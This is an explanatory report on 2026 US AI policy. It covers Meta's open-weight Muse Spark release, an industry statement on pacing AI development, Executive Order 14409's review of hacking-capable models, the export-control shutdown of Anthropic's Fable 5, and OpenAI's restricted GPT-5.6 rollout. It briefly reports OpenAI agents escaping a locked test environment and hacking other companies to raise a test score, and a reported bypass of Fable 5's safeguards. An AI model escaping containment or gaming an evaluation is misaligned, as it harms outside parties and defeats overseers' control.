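By then, 1.2 was no longer close to Meta's best model. The company had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without deciding whether to publish its weights, and on October 12 it had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, as a hosted service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Wang explained that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for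 competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta was now doing much the same with Muse Wonder, although it sold access to the model.

In October, Meta published an open version of Muse Spark, although Wang had called the original unsuitable for this in April. Meta said it had given the open version extra safety training and that the model met its safety policy's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report soon. But it didn't say in the announcement whether it had tested malicious fine-tuning, which matters more than extra refusals once anyone can retrain the model.

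Competition from China may also have influenced the decision. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert, who follows open models closely, ranks Muse Spark Open well above any earlier American open model but behind two Chinese ones, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had come out in July and August. Stronger open models elsewhere reduce the marginal risk of publishing another, which is a safety argument for release. They also give Meta a commercial reason to publish before developers settle on Chinese models. The timing fits both reasons, so it cannot show which mattered more to Meta.

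The licence shows a more direct commercial interest. According to Lambert, a company earning more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model. Other developers use similar terms to get a share of revenue when hosting companies sell access to their models. Meta also requires products to display the words "Built with Muse" and restricts how people may use the model and its outputs, so Muse Spark Open is open-weight but not open source. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

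### The call to pace AI development

While Meta was preparing to publish more weights, employees across the industry were asking for a way to slow AI development. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026, they asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

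The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Sutskever, who by then ran his own company. Signatures reached 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

A week earlier, on July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities. That is a larger concession than his remark about open source, because it concerns how fast OpenAI builds all its models, including the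 closed ones it sells.

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Even if every laboratory would prefer a slower race, one that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to the others. Asking for government help is therefore consistent with sincere concern, but also with self-interest, since limits that bind everyone could help today's leaders keep their lead. But such limits would also delay the leaders' own products, so self-interest explains this request less fully than it explained keeping GPT-4 secret.

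Many signers had no company policy to defend. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymous signers gain no publicity, so at least some of the concern was probably genuine. The list doesn't show how widely their colleagues shared that concern.

Signing was consistent with Amodei's earlier positions. Anthropic has always kept the weights of its Claude models private, and in July he repeated his warnings about misuse while denying that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights. His concern about speed also predated the statement. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI was moving far faster than political institutions could respond. Four years earlier, he wrote, models could barely program, and now they wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies.

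"Pacing the Frontier" concerned how fast companies develop AI, whether or not they publish the weights, so OpenAI could sign a July letter defending open-weight models while its chief scientist signed the paper. A limit on development would apply before a company decides how to release a model, so it could cover a future open model from Meta as well as a closed one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

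## Why did the Trump administration turn to oversight in 2026, and what did it order?

Mainly because of one closed model, the Trump administration had already begun to turn toward oversight when AI leaders asked Washington in July 2026 for tools to slow development. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to let the government examine the models that are best at hacking before other outside partners get them. He had refused to sign a nearly identical draft twelve days earlier.

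### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was general-purpose, but it proved unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which use a flaw to crash a machine or take control of it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

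Anthropic's researchers compared Mythos Preview with the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect their models to gain it too.

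The British government's testers found a smaller but still clear advance. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

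Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI pooled about fifteen hacking tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

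Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to fix as much as possible before someone else built a similar model, a head start that depends on keeping the weights private. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, but warned that attackers might gain first if laboratories released such models carelessly.

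### The argument inside the administration

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). That Friday, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision, though it had discussed the model with officials beforehand.

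The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even so, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive on April 17. One official complained to Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, Axios, 2026). Anthropic gained politically from the alarm, but the British tests gave officials a reason for concern that didn't depend on trusting the company.

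The White House influenced who could use the model before it had any written policy. It opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic denied any shortage. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) calls this an ad hoc licensing process for one model, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, did not get the same scrutiny. The objection did not last, and on June 2, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

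Officials disagreed about how far to go. On May 6 Hassett said the White House was considering an order that would require companies to prove risky models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Wiles publicly rebuked him. She and Bessent wanted companies to give the government an early look at their models voluntarily (Politico, summarised in TechCentral.ie, *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions, largely to keep risky models from China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, wanted a lighter approach than either group.

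Agencies also disagreed over who should do the testing. The Commerce Department already had a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and on May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later the announcement disappeared from the department's website. The National Cyber Director's office had proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence instead. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. One person called the dispute a "knife fight" in Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. CAISI had working relationships with the companies, but its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the national security agencies'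 hacking expertise.

Bessent thought the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

The White House scheduled a signing ceremony for May 21 and cancelled it a few hours beforehand. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would in practice work like a licence and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Some reports said the ceremony was cancelled because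 several chief executives couldn't attend.

The order Trump signed on June 2 was almost the same as the May draft, which Gizmodo reproduced in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. It cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period, and that he and another White House official had pushed for the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). But the May draft already contained that clause word for word, so adding it can't have changed Trump's mind. In BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the delay but lost the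 larger fight.

There is strong evidence that Mythos prompted the order, although the order names no model. Senior officials met about Mythos within hours of its announcement, Hassett publicly connected the planned vetting to models that "create vulnerabilities", and the order's threshold concerns only hacking. The influence of public opinion is harder to establish. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to require testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing. These pressures may have helped revive the order after May 21, but accounts of the negotiations attribute much more influence to Sacks, Bessent and the technology companies.

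### How the review works

The order has two main parts. The first, on defence, requires agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. It also requires the Treasury to set up a "clearinghouse" where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. The second part, section 3, creates the review of new models. The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

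Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to design the process. They had to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Read literally, the provision has the director of the NSA, the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects national security systems, set the threshold after consulting other officials. It doesn't specify who applies the threshold to a particular model, but whoever sets a secret threshold largely decides which models it covers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the government could widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

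Suppose an imaginary company, Alder, is finishing a closed model in August. It hopes to give the model to a bank and an electricity company on October 1 and to sell access to everyone later.

1. Alder asks the government whether its model is covered. Nothing in the order makes it ask.
2. The government runs the classified tests and finds that the model is over the threshold. It shares its assessment with Alder "as appropriate", so Alder may never learn exactly what the tests measured.
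3. Alder gives the government access on September 1, 30 days before the partners are due to receive the model. The government must protect Alder's trade secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff. Thirty days is the maximum, and Alder could offer a week.
4. Alder and the government choose the early partners together. Officials might suggest adding a company that makes widely used operating systems. The order doesn't explain who decides if they disagree.
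5. The partners receive the model on October 1 and use it to find and repair flaws in their systems.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be before the public does. The order sets no minimum time between the two releases, so Alder could open the model to everyone on October 2 and give the partners only one day's head start. Alder could also keep the model restricted for a year, as Anthropic might have done with Mythos Preview.

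If the testers conclude on September 20 that the model is too dangerous to release, they can tell Alder, and Alder may well listen, but section 3 gives them no power to stop the release. Before the May draft reached Trump, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft postponed the question of what to do about a dangerous model. The signed order also left that question open.

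Under section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, or any other required permission, for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Declining to authorise licensing is weaker than forbidding it, so Sacks overstated the clause when he wrote, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. Section 5 also preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two of Anthropic's models.

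The order may have changed less for the largest companies than its history suggests. Five of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order largely as an extension of that testing to more agencies. But the order also gave the NSA a formal role and the government a say in who gets the most capable models first.

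Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the head start will achieve much, because finding flaws is often easier than getting people to install the fixes. School districts and water plants already struggle to install them, and the federal government has cut its own cybersecurity staff. His colleague Vinh Nguyen worries more about the threshold. He explains in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that a model that looks unremarkable in a test can become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software (Ferren and Nguyen). Officials will miss such models if they set the threshold too high, but will overwhelm the few people able to do the testing if they set it too low.

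### What the order leaves out

The hacking threshold does not account for biological or chemical weapons, so a model could fall well below it and still be dangerous. Meta rated its Muse Spark model "high risk" for both before safeguards, yet the model scored zero on one of the tests Epoch AI collected, which requires carrying out a hacking operation from start to finish. CAISI has a mandate to test for biological and chemical risks, according to the House Science Committee (2026), but the order does not mention CAISI. It only requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of CAISI's parent agency.

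The threshold also does not cover alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers and users intend. Two models with equal hacking skill would count the same, even if one hacks only when asked and the other hacks on its own initiative. Testers might notice unprompted hacking during their 30 days, but the order does not call for them to look for it.

President Biden's order of 2023 covered more dangers and left companies less choice:

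| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Initially, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for biological models | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, escape from human control | Hacking |
| Companies' duty | Must report to the government | None |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures, test results | Use of the model for up to 30 days |
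| Permission to release | Not required | Not required |
| Open weights | A public study and recommendations | Nothing specific |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts Trump's partnership with industry with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The approaches do differ, but neither president required companies to get approval before releasing a model. Biden's public threshold was based on the amount of computation, so companies could check whether they had crossed it, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Trump's threshold is based on a direct test of an ability, but officials can't test a model without access to it, so they depend on the developer to come forward. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

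Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had also given CAISI's parent agency access to major new models for hands-on testing before and after release.

Trump's order does not mention open weights. The closest it comes is the word "publication" in section 3(c), which lists activities for which the section authorises no licence. The review applies to "AI models" without distinguishing between open and closed ones. If Alder planned to publish its weights on October 1, the order would still allow it to offer the government 30 days with the model first. The decision to leave out American open-weight models therefore came later, when officials put the order into practice.

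## How did export law come to shut down a hosted model?

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that did not authorise licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the requirement 18 days later. The government had never used export law to control access to a model that runs on its developer's own servers, and lawyers disagree about whether it had the power to do so.

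### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with separate screening programs that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US and British governments to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

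The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials treated this as a serious threat, while Anthropic treated it as a minor flaw. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

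The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told chief executive Dario Amodei to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary beyond citing laws, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

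The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off every user of both models, which it could do within hours because the weights had never left its control. Its older models kept running. It is hard to see what narrower step would have complied that evening, though the political scientist Andrew Reddie notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

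Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick lifted some of them. He let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and he let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement. The model with weaker safeguards therefore came back first, but officials could see exactly who would get it, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

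Lutnick withdrew the remaining requirements on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new screening program that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. Spencer Fane lists three commitments in the withdrawal letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 was available only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

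### The letter and the two laws behind it

BIS usually controls a product by adding it to the public list of restricted items. It can act faster by sending a company a private "is informed" letter, which says the company now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Public rules often follow those letters, which concern specific customers. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person in the world.

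Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two sources of authority he cited. One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that an item is going to a military-intelligence user in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a country under the strictest American controls. Under paragraph (b), BIS can also require a licence, whatever the exporter knows, by informing it that there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach such a user. BIS reviews applications under the section with a presumption of denial.

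But the letter reached well beyond that risk. A Canadian accountant who uses Fable 5 has nothing to do with Chinese military intelligence, yet the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to serve her. The government would point to the risk of diversion. An online account is easy to share or to open under a false name, so a model available in Canada is in practice also available to a determined Chinese agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

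A second gap is the definition of "military-intelligence end use", which covers developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain listed military items in support of a military-intelligence organisation. Hacking a power company with a chatbot's help fits that definition only if the hacking involves one of those items. Lutnick did not explain which uses he had in mind.

His other authority was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. In the text published by FindLaw, the president must run a regular process in which several agencies identify these technologies, with public notice and comment. The Commerce Secretary then controls exports of those technologies. He can use interim controls, "such as by informing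 a person that a license is required", wording that supports the use of a private letter.

Section 744.22(b) and section 4817 both apply to an "export", a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. Neither gives BIS a general power to shut down a product. If Anthropic exports nothing when it answers a customer's question, BIS has nothing to license.

### An engineer in California

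The letter relied on the deemed-export rule for foreigners inside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing "technology" or source code (the instructions a programmer writes) to a foreigner in the country counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* excludes US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals" from the rule.

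Suppose an Indian engineer works in San Jose on a temporary visa. On the evening of June 12 she asks Fable 5 why her company's billing program keeps crashing. A server in Oregon runs the model and sends back an explanation and six corrected lines of code.

She has no green card, so she is a foreign person. Nothing has left the United States, so the only possible export is a deemed one, and whether there was one depends on what Anthropic released to her. She has the explanation and the six lines, but not the model's weights, its design or the code that runs it. If Anthropic released only the answer, and a repair to a billing program is not controlled technology, there was no export and Anthropic needed no licence. If letting her use the model counts as releasing it, Anthropic made a deemed export of Fable 5 to India. India is not among the countries of concern named in section 744.22, but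 the letter made no exception for it.

Anthropic, meanwhile, sees an account belonging to an American company and a Californian internet address. Neither shows her citizenship.

Changing the facts a little changes the legal answer, though not always the result under the letter:

| What happens | Is it an export under the rules and BIS's earlier guidance? | Did the June 12 letter require a licence? |
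|---|---|---|
| The engineer has a green card | No | No |
| She asks her question on a visit to Bengaluru | No export of software; the answer itself might contain technology | Yes |
| She works for Anthropic in California and handles the weights | Probably, as a deemed export to India | Yes |
| Anthropic sends the weights to a server in India | Yes | Yes |

The letter therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own foreign researchers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out that the letter could have barred some of the people needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's June 26 exemption removed that obstacle for Mythos 5.

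### Is access an export?

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told cloud companies that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power over the internet. In a January 2009 opinion, it reasoned that the provider ships or transmits no goods, software or technology to the user (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). It added that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, the check that Anthropic would have needed in 2026. Two years later, BIS found that a provider needs no deemed-export licence for foreign staff who maintain its cloud systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

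A third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is closer to the case of a chatbot. It concerned customers who use a finished program on the provider's server without downloading it, and it concluded that there was "no export of software". Companies have relied widely on all three opinions, and Mayer Brown noted on June 30 that they were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House had also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill is at least a sign that many members of Congress thought BIS lacked this power, though they sometimes legislate to confirm a power that an agency already has.

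*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, makes the fullest case against the letter. Its argument depends on the meaning of "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has usually taken "release" to mean handing over something like source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets a reply without seeing the weights, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the model.

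Commerce could reply that a model's answers do reveal the model, since a rival can use them for distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay compares distillation to working backward from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can laboriously recover something like the source code this way, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

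This comparison is legally sound but technically weaker, because distillation can be surprisingly cheap. A better objection is that one person's questions reveal very little about the model. The risk of distillation gives BIS a reason to control customers who send questions in bulk, but not to stop the engineer in San Jose.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might rely on the published exclusion, because the company had distributed Fable 5 so widely. 

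That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because Anthropic could hardly argue both that users never received the model and that it had published the model to them.

The government's best case starts from a clause in the 2014 opinion. Just before finding no export of software, BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". The export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's answers arguably fit that definition, such as instructions that help someone build controlled hacking tools. If Anthropic sends such an answer to a foreigner, it has released technology even though the model stays where it is. The 2009 opinion gives Anthropic little protection here, because the customers in that opinion brought their own programs and the provider could not see what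 they ran, whereas Fable 5 composes the answer itself.

That argument covers only dangerous answers, but the letter covered all answers. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and that blocking all access was therefore the only way to prevent illegal exports. The legal question would then depend on how good the safeguards were, which the two sides already disagreed about.

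This theory also faces good objections. Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning particular answers, and Mayer Brown notes that he never identified the controlled items for which the models supplied the necessary information. BIS has also said that "potential access" is not a release, and an answer that nobody has requested yet looks like potential access. Rozenshtein's theory could support a licence requirement for working attack code, or perhaps a demand for better screening. It gives weak support for restricting a repair to a billing program, and the worldwide ban probably went too far under the rules as written.

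Other legal powers would also have had problems. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services provided to Russia, but the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials" to protect the free flow of published information and ideas. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export regulations have no such limit. But section 4817, one of the two laws Lutnick cited, bars the Commerce Secretary from using it against anything described in the same exemption. If a model's answers are informational materials, he could not have relied on section 4817 to control them.

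An Anthropic customer made that argument in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute.

### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, who would decide when access could return, and whether other developers should expect similar letters.

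The members asked whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the same ability and remained unrestricted. Anthropic's tests suggest that some did have the ability. It reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. But these tests covered only what the researchers had found, and officials may have feared that the same method, or a better one, would unlock much more of what Mythos 5 could do.

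At a House budget hearing on July 14, a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied (S&P Global, 2026). He cited the government's own evaluation of the risks and said that this work belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since even strong safeguards may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the government has not published the evaluation that would settle the question.

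Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, and said it did not need to. Other departments have a say in licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to tell a company that it must apply for one.

Kessler appears to be right about section 744.22, because paragraph (b) requires no consultation. His position is harder to defend under section 4817, which lets the Secretary control technology that the agencies have identified together, after public notice. The statute provides interim controls as a way of restricting technology that the agencies have already identified. Kessler could argue that these controls exist so that the government can act before a slow process ends. But unless some earlier process had identified models like these, Lutnick's use of section 4817 skipped a step that Congress had required.

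Senators were still raising concerns about "process, transparency, and strategic effect" in an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

### What the withdrawal left undecided

Lutnick lifted the controls because Anthropic had dealt with the risks to his satisfaction. He did not concede that the original order had exceeded his powers, and he reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The detailed terms of those commitments are not public. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for bringing the controls back and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also doesn't specify what would lead to a similar letter being sent to another developer.

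The withdrawal may also keep the courts from deciding whether access is an export. Legion had asked a judge to cancel the order, which no longer exists, and judges often decline to rule on a dispute that has ended.

BIS could settle much of this by writing a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a temporary category on the list of restricted items to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers could then check their own models before release. Kessler told the committee that the restrictions were a step toward objective standards across the government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). At the same hearing, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

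Rozenshtein would rather have Congress set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic has asked for something similar. Even in its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

Until BIS or Congress acts, companies that sell hosted AI face contradictory positions from the same agency. Under the 2009 opinion, a cloud provider does not have to ask where its customers come from, but the June 12 letter required Anthropic to know this by that evening.

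## Is the review of closed models voluntary?

Legally, the review is voluntary. No company has to show the government an unreleased model, and Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for refusing. But two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models offline, OpenAI held back its newest model because the White House asked it to. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI could have refused without consequences, partly because the administration has kept the rules of the review secret.

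### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public in late June. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

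Officials had reason to look closely at Sol, the strongest of GPT‑5.6's three versions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while generating about a third as much text. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit. It did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself, and OpenAI rated it below the company's "critical" level for hacking.

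On June 26 OpenAI released the model only to selected partners, around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said it shared names with the government, which gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). But its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Both descriptions could fit the same procedure, because feedback would amount to approval if OpenAI dropped every name that officials disliked.

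OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and its announcement said it was releasing the model in phases for safety reasons, because tests cannot capture every way people might use it. But Altman wrote that day that the model was launching in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", in a post quoted in Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress. Safety may explain some of OpenAI's caution, but the limit on who could use the model came from the government.

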